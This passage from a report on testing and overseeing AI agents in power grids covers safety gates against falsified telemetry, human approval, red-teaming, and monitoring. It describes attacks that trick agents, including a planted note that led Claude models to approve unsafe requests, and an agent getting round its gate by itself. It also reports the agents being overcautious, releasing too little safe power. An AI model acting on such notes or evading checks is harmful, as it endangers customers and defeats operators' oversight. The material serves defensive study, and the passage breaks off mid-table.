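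Xia's alternative gate also takes voltage readings from four smart meters, which reach the utility through a channel the attacker does not control. It approves a request only if the ordinary gate approves it and, at every one of those meters,

y + Δv ≤ V_max + τ

where y is the voltage the meter reads now, Δv is the rise that the model predicts the action will cause there, V_max is the limit, and τ is a tolerance, which Xia set to zero in the main test.

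The solar street shows why this works. An intruder makes the substation appear to be at 415 volts when it is at 425. The houses are exporting 30 kilowatts, and the agent asks to raise this to 50. The ordinary gate adds the 24 volts that 50 kilowatts would cause to the false 415, predicts 439 and approves. The new gate starts from a smart meter at the houses, which already reads 439. It adds about 10 volts for the extra 20 kilowatts, predicts 449 and refuses. The false reading hardly affects the predicted rise, which depends mainly on the cable and the size of the change.

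The results depend on how the gate uses its evidence as well as on where the evidence comes from.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, telemetry falsified | Safe requests refused, data honest |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the agent's data | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the solar installations for their readings again | 94% | 3% |
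| Checks whether four independent meters agree with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Applies the formula to the four meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| Same, with a small trial step before the full change | 3.1% | 22% |

A larger safety margin helps only if the gate also refuses most safe requests, and an attacker who knows the margin can allow for it. Asking the compromised installations again is useless because the attacker answers with the same false values. The independent meters do only moderately well if the gate just checks whether their readings disagree with the reported voltages, since the attacker can keep the false voltages close enough to the true ones for the difference to look like meter error.

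Xia also tried feeding the four meter readings into the network estimate, as many engineers probably would. With both gates set to refuse about 10 per cent of safe requests, this approach approved 32 per cent of unsafe ones, against 8 per cent for the formula. The four accurate readings were mixed with many false ones and moved the estimate only a sixth of the way back towards the truth. Setting the estimator to treat all solar telemetry as unreliable cut unsafe approvals to 10 per cent, but the utility would have to know in advance which channel to distrust.

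#### The price in refused requests

The 22 per cent refusal rate for safe requests is high partly because the test used requests chosen for being close to the limit. Using the formula without the trial step, the gate refused 56 per cent of safe requests that ended within 0.25 per cent of the limit, but only 1 per cent of those that ended between 0.75 and 1 per cent away. On the solar street, 0.25 per cent is about one volt. If a meter there reads a volt too high, the gate will block a safe cap, and if it reads a volt too low, the gate may let an unsafe one through. More accurate meters reduce both problems.

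On-demand meter readings also take minutes, so the utility should not wait for them before lowering the cap. Lowering the cap cannot push the houses over 440 volts.

#### Attacks adapted to the gate

Those attacks were designed against the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker prepare for the new one, knowing its rules and settings but not what the meters would read. The new gate still used some telemetry to predict the rise, and an attack through that telemetry got 87 per cent of unsafe requests approved on a fresh set of cases. Xia removed this weakness by calculating the rise from the operator's caps, which the attacker could not change. After the repair, adapted attacks succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent against the gate that used meter readings in its estimate.

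Most of the remaining violations were small. The repaired gate approved 1.7 per cent of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5 per cent. The 20 per cent figure could be higher against a more inventive attacker, because this one chose from a fixed set of 18 candidates per case. Xia had also predicted that at least 90 per cent of these attacks would shift the predicted rise by no more than 0.2 per cent, but only 71 per cent stayed within that range.

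#### Mistakes in the records

Wrong records were harder to deal with than false telemetry. Distribution cables carry three phases, and records sometimes list a solar installation on the wrong one. When the records contained this mistake, the ordinary gate approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests and the new gate 12 per cent. The meters did not provide an independent check, because the gate uses the same faulty records to decide which phase each meter is on. When a cable's impedance (its resistance and reactance together) was 60 per cent higher than recorded, the ordinary gate approved 24 per cent of unsafe requests and the new gate 10 per cent.

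An error in the recorded resistance of the solar street's cable has a similar effect. If the true resistance is 0.3 ohms and the records give 0.2, an export of 30 kilowatts puts the houses at about 437 volts with the substation at 415. The meter reads this correctly. When the agent asks to raise the export to 36 kilowatts, the model predicts a rise of 3 volts, to just under 440, but the real rise is more than 4 volts, to 441.

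The trial step is meant to catch this: the gate applies part of the change and compares the actual rise with the prediction. With half the step, though, the two differ by only 0.7 volts, little more than the random variation between two readings in Xia's simulation. The utility's own requirement, which uses the highest plausible resistance, would stop this cap more reliably, but only if its engineers had considered 0.3 ohms plausible.

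### Can the agent do its own checking?

Xia also tested AI agents as the proposer, using three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5). The agents could see the network estimate, run the model and read the independent meters. Across two kinds of falsified telemetry, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation, although Xia had expected them to fail as the ordinary gate had. A simple script that trusted the estimate carried out every unsafe request. Without being told to, the agents read the independent meters in at least 89 per cent of episodes, noticed that the readings were too high, and reduced, refused or escalated the request.

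A planted note discouraging verification led Haiku to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, none of them at the point where the model predicted the largest rise. The note did not affect Opus. Writing the checking procedure into the agents' instructions prevented these full approvals but did not clearly help with phase errors. Haiku's violations fell from four to one in 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet's rose from one to four, and Opus's rose from none to two. These numbers are too small to show a real difference either way.

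When Xia applied the gate to the decisions the agents had made without those instructions, it removed seven violations and added none. The agents were already cautious, sometimes unnecessarily. On safe requests with honest data, they released only 68 to 76 per cent of the solar power requested, while the trusting script behind the gate released 96 per cent.

In the last trial, two of the agents could use the gate as a tool. They could act without it in the voluntary version, but in the mandatory version their caps took effect only if the gate had approved those exact caps.

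| Proposer | Checking | Episodes in which it used the gate | Violations in 164 unsafe cases | Safe release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Voluntary | 93% | 10 | 77% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Mandatory | 99.7% | 12 | 72% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Voluntary | 100% | 11 | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Mandatory | 100% | 14 | 79% |
| Script that never checks | Voluntary | 0% | 72 | 97% |
| Script that never checks | Mandatory | 0% | 0 | 0% |

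Making the check mandatory did not reduce the agents' violations. Almost all of them came from caps that the gate had wrongly approved, mostly because of phase errors, so forcing the agents to consult the gate more often could not help, though a better gate would have.

Voluntary checking fails if an agent stops checking, perhaps after an update or a successful attack. The script in the last two rows represents such an agent, and making the check mandatory prevented all 72 of its violations. Safe release was 2 to 5 percentage points lower with the mandatory check. This difference may have been chance, and even if it was real, it is a small loss for the added protection. Xia tested one family of models on one network, with attackers who did not adapt to the agents' checks, so other agents may not behave as well.

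Simpler guardrails have done their narrower jobs well. Mylonas and colleagues switched off the guardrails in the Greek digital twin one at a time. Without the format check, half of 36 malformed requests went through, and without the list of approved tools, the agent sent out all nine calls to a forbidden tool. With all the guardrails on, the rules, including the one requiring an operator's approval, held in all 1,416 runs across four models.

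In those tests, however, a script played the operator and approved the proposals. In three runs, the agent's proposal covered only one of the two power lines named in the request. The system correctly held each proposal for approval, but the tests could not show whether a person would have noticed the missing line.

### Does human approval count as a safeguard?

*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that saying a human is "in the loop" does little to explain what control that person has. An approval shows only that somebody pressed a button. It counts as a safeguard only if it stops bad actions and somebody has measured how often it does.

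The main reason to doubt human approval is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount information that contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

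| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If operators did as badly, they would miss most of the solar agent's mistakes.

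*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected but none in four others. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online workers who had little reason to care about the answer. The radiologists were also experts doing a realistic task, though, so expertise helps but isn't enough. Control room operators are experts too, but they may see hundreds of good proposals for each bad one, while the radiologists saw only ten before the errors began.

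Explanations are a popular remedy, but one experiment gives little support for them. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid's advice on manoeuvres 75 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong, so they noticed some errors. Those with a more transparent version followed the wrong advice 61 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding a second person may not help either. *Check the box!* cites a flight simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. In the same study, people did better after learning about the bias and being encouraged to verify the system.

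#### Time, workload and skill

People also take longer to step in when automation usually resolves problems for them. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, software highlighted aircraft that might come too close, and the student decided what to do. For the other half, the software resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups, it failed on 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, although the two groups caught a similar share.

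A twelve-second delay makes little difference to a cap that lasts half an hour. It matters more when a lower cap must reach the inverters within 60 seconds of an overvoltage, which is a good reason for the local controllers to lower the cap without waiting for anyone.

Students caught fewer of the failures when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual. For each point that workload rose above a student's own average, on a ten-point scale, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the software had missed. For each point that fatigue rose, the student was 1.4 times less likely to do so. Students caught more failures when they trusted the automation more than usual, but an earlier study by the same group found that rising trust slowed people down. So telling operators to trust the agent less is not an obvious solution. Professionals may respond differently from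 students doing a simplified task.

A utility can work out part of an operator's workload before testing any operators. If the solar agent manages 500 streets and proposes a new cap for each every half hour, one operator would have 3.6 seconds per proposal, which is too little time to check anything. The gate could release routine caps itself and send the operator only the ones it refuses. But if 100 of the 1,000 hourly proposals were safe but very close to the limit, a gate like Xia's would send the operator about 22 of them, as well as the unsafe ones.

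The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistake when doing so took extra work. If an operator can approve a cap with one click but must write a justification to refuse it, the design encourages approval.

Over months or years, operators may also lose the ability to do the job themselves. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* lists loss of skill among the effects of mostly monitoring automated systems, along with lapses of attention and a weaker grasp of the situation. An afternoon's experiment cannot measure this loss of skill. Staffing can also limit manual work, even when operators still have the skills, as happened at NATS. After its system failed, staff entered flight plans by hand at about 60 an hour, compared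 with a usual busy rate of 700 to 800, because the manual terminals were meant only for correcting the occasional rejected plan.

### Testing approval with planted errors

The utility can measure its operators' performance by planting errors among the agent's proposals in a simulator. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a power-grid study, describes equipment the utility could copy. Each participant worked at two consoles. One imitated the live control system, and the other let them study the problem and the software's recommendations before they acted.

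The planted errors should be rare, because people who see one bad proposal in three will soon start checking everything. For example, if 20 operators each handle 200 proposals over several shifts at their normal workload, and four of each operator's proposals are bad, the test includes 80 planted errors. The operators should know that the simulator may contain errors but not when to expect them.

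Different errors test different parts of the operator's job:

- The agent proposes 60 kilowatts while the screen correctly shows the substation at 415 volts. An attentive operator can catch this with the information in front of them.
- The main screen shows a false 415 volts, and an independent meter shows that the houses are already near the limit. This tests whether operators look at the meter.
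- The tap changer raises the voltage, and the agent proposes nothing. There is no proposal to refuse, so the operator has to notice the problem unprompted.

Many experiments leave out the last kind. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared US military cadets with the general public, acknowledges that it measured only people's tendency to follow wrong advice.

Testers should record how many bad proposals the operators rejected, how many good ones they rejected, and how long they took. An operator who rejects half of the bad proposals and half of the good ones has shown no ability to tell them apart. The same operators should set some caps without the agent, before it enters service and at intervals afterwards. If their results without it get worse over a year, they may be losing skill.

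The simulator is also a good place to compare remedies. One group might write down its own cap before seeing the agent's, and another might get a simpler way to refuse. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* set out to test the first of these with 150 members of the public judging simulated criminal cases. The utility can then keep the remedies that stop more errors without slowing the work too much.

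Some of the planted errors should be requests that the gate has already approved by mistake. Unsafe caps that pass the gate look safe on the available data, and if operators see the same data on their screens, they will probably approve nearly all of them too. In that case, if the gate misses 3 per cent of unsafe caps and operators miss 40 per cent, the share that gets past both will be close to 3 per cent, rather than the 1.2 per cent found by multiplying the two rates.

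## How are agents tested once they are in service?

Suppose the solar agent has passed its trial and now sets caps on 500 streets. Its earlier test results describe the agent, the grid and the attackers as they were at the time, and all three keep changing. The utility therefore has to keep testing, but a test that goes wrong could now damage appliances in people's homes.

### Attacking a service that must keep running

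Testers should still run most attacks on a replica, a copy of the agent with the same model, instructions, tools and gate, connected to the digital twin instead of the grid. A replica is useful only while it matches the live system, so before each session engineers can compare the two sets of settings, then give the replica the previous day's telemetry and check that it proposes roughly the same caps as the live agent set that day. If it doesn't, somebody has probably changed the live system without updating the replica.

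Some weaknesses exist only in the live system, such as a password that nobody cancelled or a forgotten network route. Testers can look for these with read-only tests. They list the live agent's permissions, check which controllers its account could reach, and find out whether the logs would show an intruder. They can also run a fuller test on one street by switching the houses to the 20-kilowatt fallback and sending the agent's orders to a recorder. The agent then reads real telemetry alongside the red team's false notes, and the recorder captures any bad order before it can take effect.

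Tests that do change something can wait for a maintenance window, a period when a failure would do little harm. The solar agent has one every night, because even a cap of 60 kilowatts can't raise the voltage when the panels produce nothing. Home batteries can export after dark, so engineers should check for those first. A railway can test when no trains run, and a water utility can test when demand is low and its tanks are full. But a test at 2 a.m. may show that a false note changes the cap without showing whether a busy operator would have noticed. A red team that needs to test in daylight should use only streets where the houses would stay below 440 volts even under the worst cap the agent can set.

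The team also writes down in advance the conditions for stopping the test. For the solar street, the test might end if any house measures more than 435 volts, if readings stop for more than a minute, or if the control room has to deal with a storm. One named person should be able to stop the test without asking anyone, and should watch meters that the red team cannot alter.

After a stop, the utility may no longer trust its agent, so it must know beforehand that the fallback works. CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to be able to return to traditional automation or manual control. Engineers can switch off the agent on a few streets on an ordinary afternoon and time how long the inverters take to reach the fallback cap. They should also have operators set caps by hand. An operator who can set 30 an hour would need nearly 17 hours for 500 streets. Operators can therefore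 manage a few difficult streets by hand, but the rest need an automatic fallback.

Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out before an incident what they can isolate without breaking production systems, and what harm could result from doing nothing. Isolating the solar agent wastes some solar power. At a waterworks where an agent schedules the pumps, isolating the agent could empty a reservoir unless somebody has prepared another schedule.

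### Threat-led testing in finance

Financial regulators have long organised test attacks on live services. The Bank of England launched its CBEST programme in 2014. The security company CovertSwarm credits CBEST and a Dutch scheme as sources for TIBER-EU, the framework the European Central Bank (ECB) approved in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires many large financial firms to run such tests.

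DORA's term is threat-led penetration testing. An ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in one system. In a threat-led test, the attackers imitate whoever would be most likely to target the firm, and they try to get past its staff and procedures as well as its software. The binding rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) serves as a handbook. A test runs roughly like this:

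1. The firm appoints a control team, which should be as small as possible and have access to the board. The team chooses which critical functions to attack, assesses the risks and hires the testers. Test managers from the supervising authority follow every stage.
2. An outside intelligence company spends about four weeks studying the firm's exposure and its likely attackers, and writes scenarios.
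3. The testers turn the scenarios into a plan. The ECB (2025) expects it to give each attacker's goal, the systems to target, the expected path and the "flags", which are the objectives the testers try to reach.
4. The testers attack live systems for at least 12 weeks. The defending staff, or blue team, do not know that it is a test. If the testers get stuck, the control team may give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can try the later steps.
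5. The testers remove their tools and securely delete stolen passwords. They replay the attack with the blue team and explore alternatives together, which practitioners call purple teaming. The firm then plans its repairs, and the authority attests that the test followed the rules.

The 2025 revision of TIBER-EU made purple teaming mandatory, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*. The test has no pass or fail result, which probably makes firms more willing to let the attackers make progress.

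The Commission keeps the test secret because staff who knew about it would be more alert. It also acknowledges that testing live systems can crash them or destroy data, and it sets strict rules for testers. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two more testers with two years each, and five references from earlier work. The testers' precautions include kill switches tied to the agreed scope and dates. Testers may not destroy equipment without authorisation, add systems outside the scope or intentionally interrupt a critical function. The ECB also tells firms to confirm before any testing that they can restore the systems involved.

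The legal news site Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms must run these tests at least every three years. The ECB (2025) notes that it can change the interval for the banks it supervises. Three years is also the normal interval under TIBER-EU, because the tests are expensive.

### What carries over to power, water and transport

The ECB lets countries extend TIBER-EU to utilities, where much of it would work well. Leg-ups are especially useful for testing an agent. If the red team spends two weeks failing to get into the solar utility's maintenance system, the control team can let it in, because the utility also needs to know what the agent and the gate would do with a false note. The final replay would also be useful, since the engineers who run the grid may never have seen an attack on an agent.

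A live attack on a utility has to end differently from one on a bank, because a bank can usually restore a corrupted database, but a utility can't restore a burnt-out appliance or take back badly dosed water. On the solar grid, the testers should stop once they can make the live agent request an unsafe cap, record that as the flag, and finish the attack on the replica. There they can also repeat the last step hundreds of times, which they couldn't do in a live exercise.

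Complete secrecy would be dangerous in a control room because an operator who believes the attack is real might disconnect a street or pull a crew away from a genuine fault. Under the Commission's rules, the control team must contain any escalation when staff detect the test. To do that in time, a utility would need a supervisor on every shift who knows about the test. That supervisor can't also be a test subject, so planting errors in a simulator is a better way to measure whether operators catch bad caps.

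Cost will be the main obstacle for a small water company, but it could share a test with other utilities. The ECB allows several organisations to take part in one test if they rely on common systems. Similarly, five utilities that use the same vendor's agent could hire one red team and add their own local limits to its scenarios. A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented incident, is cheaper. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* included infrastructure operators that were introducing AI. Staff can learn from such an exercise that nobody knows who may switch off the agent, but they cannot use it to check whether the switch works.

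Three years is also far too long to wait between tests of an agent, because the vendor may replace its model several times in that period. A utility could keep the full exercise on a three-year cycle, red-team the replica every year, and run smaller tests whenever something important changes.

### When to test again

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor replaces the model behind the agent | All simulated cases and recorded attacks, then shadow running |
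| Prompt | Engineers tell the agent to waste less solar power | All simulated cases, with extra ones near 440 volts |
| Tool | The agent gets a new weather service | Cases that use forecasts, and attacks through the new channel |
| Permission | The highest cap the agent may set rises from 30 to 60 kilowatts | The hazard analysis, and tests of the gate and fallback |
| Plant | A crew changes a tap changer's settings | Cases for the streets it feeds, after an update to the twin |
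| Threat | Attackers get faster tools | Red-teaming with a larger budget of attempts |

Utilities are most likely to miss changes in the plant and the threat, because these can happen without anyone changing the agent. CISA issued an alert about one such change in the threat on 30 November 2026. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that attackers now use sets of AI agents to break into organisations. CISA said these tools exploit the same weaknesses with the same techniques as before, but at greater speed and scale. For the solar utility, adding more attempts to its tests therefore matters more than adding a new kind of attack. With 500 independent attempts, the red team would have a better than 99 per cent chance of exposing an attack that works 1 per cent of the time.

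### Controlling changes

Most retests after a change can start with a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that engineers rerun to check that what used to work still does. The solar agent's suite would include ordinary afternoons, the unsafe actions from the hazard analysis, and every attack that has ever succeeded. Engineers have to run each case many times and compare the old and new versions' success rates. Suppose the old version handled a group of faulty-sensor cases correctly in 198 of 200 runs and the new one in 188. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 100 comparisons, so the utility should hold back the update until someone can explain the drop. Engineers should also add some new cases each time, as in the earlier tests.

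None of this helps if the vendor changes the model without warning. The utility can guard against that with version pinning, which means its software requests one exact version of the model instead of the latest. It should also pin the instructions, tools and gate settings, and record which combination passed the tests. Vendors eventually retire old versions, and an old version may contain a security flaw that the new one fixes, so pinning mostly delays the change. The contract has to require enough notice for the utility to test the new version. If the regression suite and shadow running take six weeks, 30 days' notice is too short.

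CISA and its partners also want vendors to tell customers when they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Otherwise, one utility could discover that a model confuses two substations while 20 others keep using it. The agencies recommend contracts that let the operator disable AI features.

If a new version causes trouble after its release, engineers can roll back to the previous one. They should rehearse this, partly because notes that the new version saved may still be in the agent's memory when the old version starts. Engineers therefore also have to restore the memory to its earlier state. The streets can run on the fallback in the meantime.

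#### The FDA's change control plans

Medical device makers have a similar problem, because a significant change to a device can require a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, how it will test and release them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without another submission, but changes outside the plan may need one.

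The solar utility could write a plan of this kind with its vendor. The vendor might retrain the weather forecaster every spring, if the new version passes the regression suite and forecasts at least as accurately as the old one. A new tool or a higher maximum cap would need a full review. Replacing the underlying language model would also need one, because nobody can specify in advance how the new model's behaviour will differ.

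The FDA approves each plan, and the manufacturer is responsible for its device. A utility's plan would probably lack that authority, because the utility may have no regulator that approves individual agents and often rents the model from another company. Its plan would depend on the contract and on its own willingness to refuse an update.

### Monitoring between tests

Monitoring can catch changes that nobody thought to report. CISA and its partners recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every AI component, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from any person or other machine. Without a separate identity, an engineer may not be able to tell whether the agent or an operator set a cap.

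The solar utility should watch for falls as well as rises:

| What to count | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late readings (inputs) | Sensors are failing, or somebody is jamming a link | A device is filling gaps with old values |
| Cap changes per street (actions) | The agent and the tap changer are reacting to each other | The agent has stopped responding to the grid |
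| Requests the gate refuses | The agent has become worse, or somebody is attacking it | The gate's data make the grid look safer than it is |
| Operators' overrides | The agent has become worse, or operators have lost trust in it | Operators have stopped checking |
| Near misses, such as 435 to 440 volts at a house | The safety margin is shrinking | Meters no longer report high values |
| Difference between predicted and measured voltage | The model is drifting | The "measurement" is really another prediction |

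Individual alarms are hard to make reliable because unsafe caps are rare. Suppose one cap in 1,000 is unsafe, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of unsafe caps and 1 per cent of safe ones. Out of 100,000 caps, it flags 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only about one alarm in 12 is real, and staff may soon ignore them all. CISA and its partners tell operators to compare the expected false alarms with how often real problems occur. Immediate alarms are best kept for direct measurements of danger, such as a reading above 440 volts at a house, while engineers review subtler signals over a week or so.

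### A control chart for overrides

Control charts come from factories, where engineers use them to tell ordinary variation from a real change in a process. CISA and its partners suggest the same kind of statistics for AI that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. The method works just as well for the solar agent's override rate.

In this invented example, operators review a random sample of 400 caps a week and change any they disagree with. Over 20 normal weeks, they changed 320 of 8,000, which is 4 per cent. The control limits are

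p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the normal rate and n is the number of caps reviewed each week. The square root comes to 0.98 percentage points, so the limits are about 1.1 and 6.9 per cent. In a sample of 400, that means 4 or fewer overrides, or 28 or more, fall outside them. If nothing has changed, this happens by chance about once every five years.

The utility adds a warning line two standard deviations above normal, so 24 overrides in a week trigger a warning. Managers agree on the responses before the agent enters service. Engineers investigate after two warnings in a row. If a week has 28 or more overrides, the utility switches every street to the fallback. If a week has 4 or fewer, it runs a planted-error test, because the operators may have stopped reading.

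| Week | Overrides in 400 caps | Rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3.8% | None |
| 2 | 18 | 4.5% | None |
| 3 | 17 | 4.3% | None |
| 4 | 24 | 6.0% | First warning |
| 5 | 26 | 6.5% | Second warning, engineers investigate |
| 6 | 31 | 7.8% | Fallback on all 500 streets |

After week 5, the engineers rerun the regression suite, and the agent passes. After week 6, the duty manager doesn't wait for an explanation, because at the normal rate, 31 or more overrides would occur in fewer than one week in 2,000. Operators also review only 400 of the 168,000 caps the agent sets each week, so whatever they are catching probably affects many caps that nobody reviews.

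While the streets are on the fallback, the engineers sort the overrides by location. Nineteen of the 31 come from streets fed by one substation. A crew changed the tap changer's settings there in week 4, and nobody told the team that maintains the digital twin. The agent passed the regression suite because the twin still had the old settings. The utility returns the other streets to the agent after checking that their records are current. The affected streets stay on the fallback until the agent passes its tests in a corrected twin.

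The formula assumes that each override is independent, but one stretch of unusual weather can lead operators to override caps on dozens of streets. Engineers should check how much the rate varied during the 20 normal weeks. If its standard deviation was 1.5 points instead of about 1, the upper limit would be 8.5 per cent and week 6 would not have crossed it. Engineers also need a separate baseline for winter.

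The chart is also slow. Nearly three weeks passed between the crew's visit and the fallback. A daily chart would show a large change sooner, but with only 57 caps a day its upper limit would be almost 12 per cent, and this change would probably not have exceeded it. To guard against physical danger, the utility still relies on the rule that lowers the cap within 60 seconds of an overvoltage.

### The October 2026 incident practices

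Staff need to know what to do when monitoring shows that an agent has done something it should not have. The ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October cover incident response from preparation to public reporting. The last column applies them to the solar utility.

| Stage | Practices | At the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Limited permissions, an automatic fallback and regular drills |
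| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Control charts, and meters the agent cannot alter |
| Respond | 5. Keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | Copying the logs and the agent's memory before a rollback |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | Tests of the gate and the agent's permissions before streets return to its control |
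| Report | 8. Working with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Contacting customers, the vendor and other users of the agent, and making any report the law requires |

The practices address training and evaluation first and deployment second. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), the agencies were thinking especially of models that are awaiting release or have reduced safeguards. A laboratory can usually end a test by shutting down the agent, but a utility that does so must also keep its service running. It should therefore read the sixth practice together with its own fallback plan.

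The agencies' definition of an incident is also narrower than a utility needs. An "SI control incident" involves significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take. This includes the solar agent finding a way around the gate by itself, but not raising a cap because an attacker planted a maintenance note, although the voltage at the houses may be the same in both cases. The utility should log both and record the cause separately. NIST and its partners also include near misses, which can reveal a weak control before anyone gets hurt.

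CyberScoop reports that the agencies want senior executives, once they know the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart work. But an executive may take hours to reach, so a utility should let the shift supervisor stop the agent but require an executive's approval to restart it.

The agencies also caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because they have too much data for people to read. The solar utility has less reason to do so, because an ordinary program can check every one of the 24,000 daily caps its agent sets against fixed limits.

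Official advice for organisations that use agents is still developing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists work still to do, including updating NIST's general incident guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Until that work is done, the solar utility has to settle those responsibilities in its contract. The contract should say who at the vendor will respond if the agent starts setting strange caps on a Saturday afternoon, how quickly they will respond, and which of the vendor's logs the utility's engineers may see.

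## How much can test results prove?

By this point the solar utility has results from simulations, attacks and months of service. Whether they are good enough depends on how often the system is allowed to fail, and engineers who build protective equipment already have figures for that. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each sets a target range for dangerous failures of a safety function, such as a circuit that disconnects an inverter when the voltage gets too high.

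A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. If demands come no more than once a year, the target is a maximum share of demands on which the function fails. If they come more often, or the function works continuously, the target is a maximum number of failures per hour.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands needed | Failure-free running needed |
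|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 300 | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 | 34,000 years |

The last two columns show roughly how much testing it takes to support the least demanding end of each range at 95 per cent confidence.

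These targets suit the gate or the fallback better than the agent, because the agent is not a safety function. They are strict even for the gate. The agent requests 24,000 caps a day, so if one in 1,000 were unsafe, the gate would face about one demand an hour and the hourly targets would apply. A gate that missed 3 per cent of those demands would fail 0.03 times an hour, which is 3,000 times the SIL 1 maximum.

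### The rule of three

The testing columns follow from a short calculation. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so the tester looks for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

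p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 100 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 trials are too few to show that.

To support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the utility needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the strictest end of SIL 4, it needs three billion failure-free hours, or more than 300,000 years.

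With one failure in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the utility would need 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to support the same claim. If engineers repair the fault, they have a new version, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

### No violations in 174 requests

Xia's AI agents caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests with falsified telemetry. The rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate at 1.7 per cent. Xia reports 2.1 per cent, which matches a two-sided 95 per cent interval, where the upper tail is 2.5 per cent instead of 5. Both bounds are valid, but a utility comparing two vendors' bounds should check that they use the same convention.

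Whether the trials are independent matters more. The 174 requests came from testing three models against two attackers in each of 29 situations on the grid. If the situation alone decided whether an agent failed, there would be only 29 independent trials, and the bound would be about 10 per cent. The right bound is probably between 1.7 and 10 per cent. A utility that plans to use just one of the models has only 58 relevant requests, which give a bound of 5 per cent even if all 58 were independent.

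The result of zero violations also applies to only one kind of fault. When the records listed solar installations on the wrong phase, the same agents caused five violations in 69 unsafe requests. All the requests were deliberately set close to the voltage limit, so neither figure estimates how often an agent would fail in normal operation.

### Thirteen failures against eighteen

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost the fewest replayed sessions in Lee and colleagues' simulated nuclear control room, and Gemma 4 26B lost the most. A buyer might conclude that Claude is the safer choice.

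| Model | Sessions lost | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
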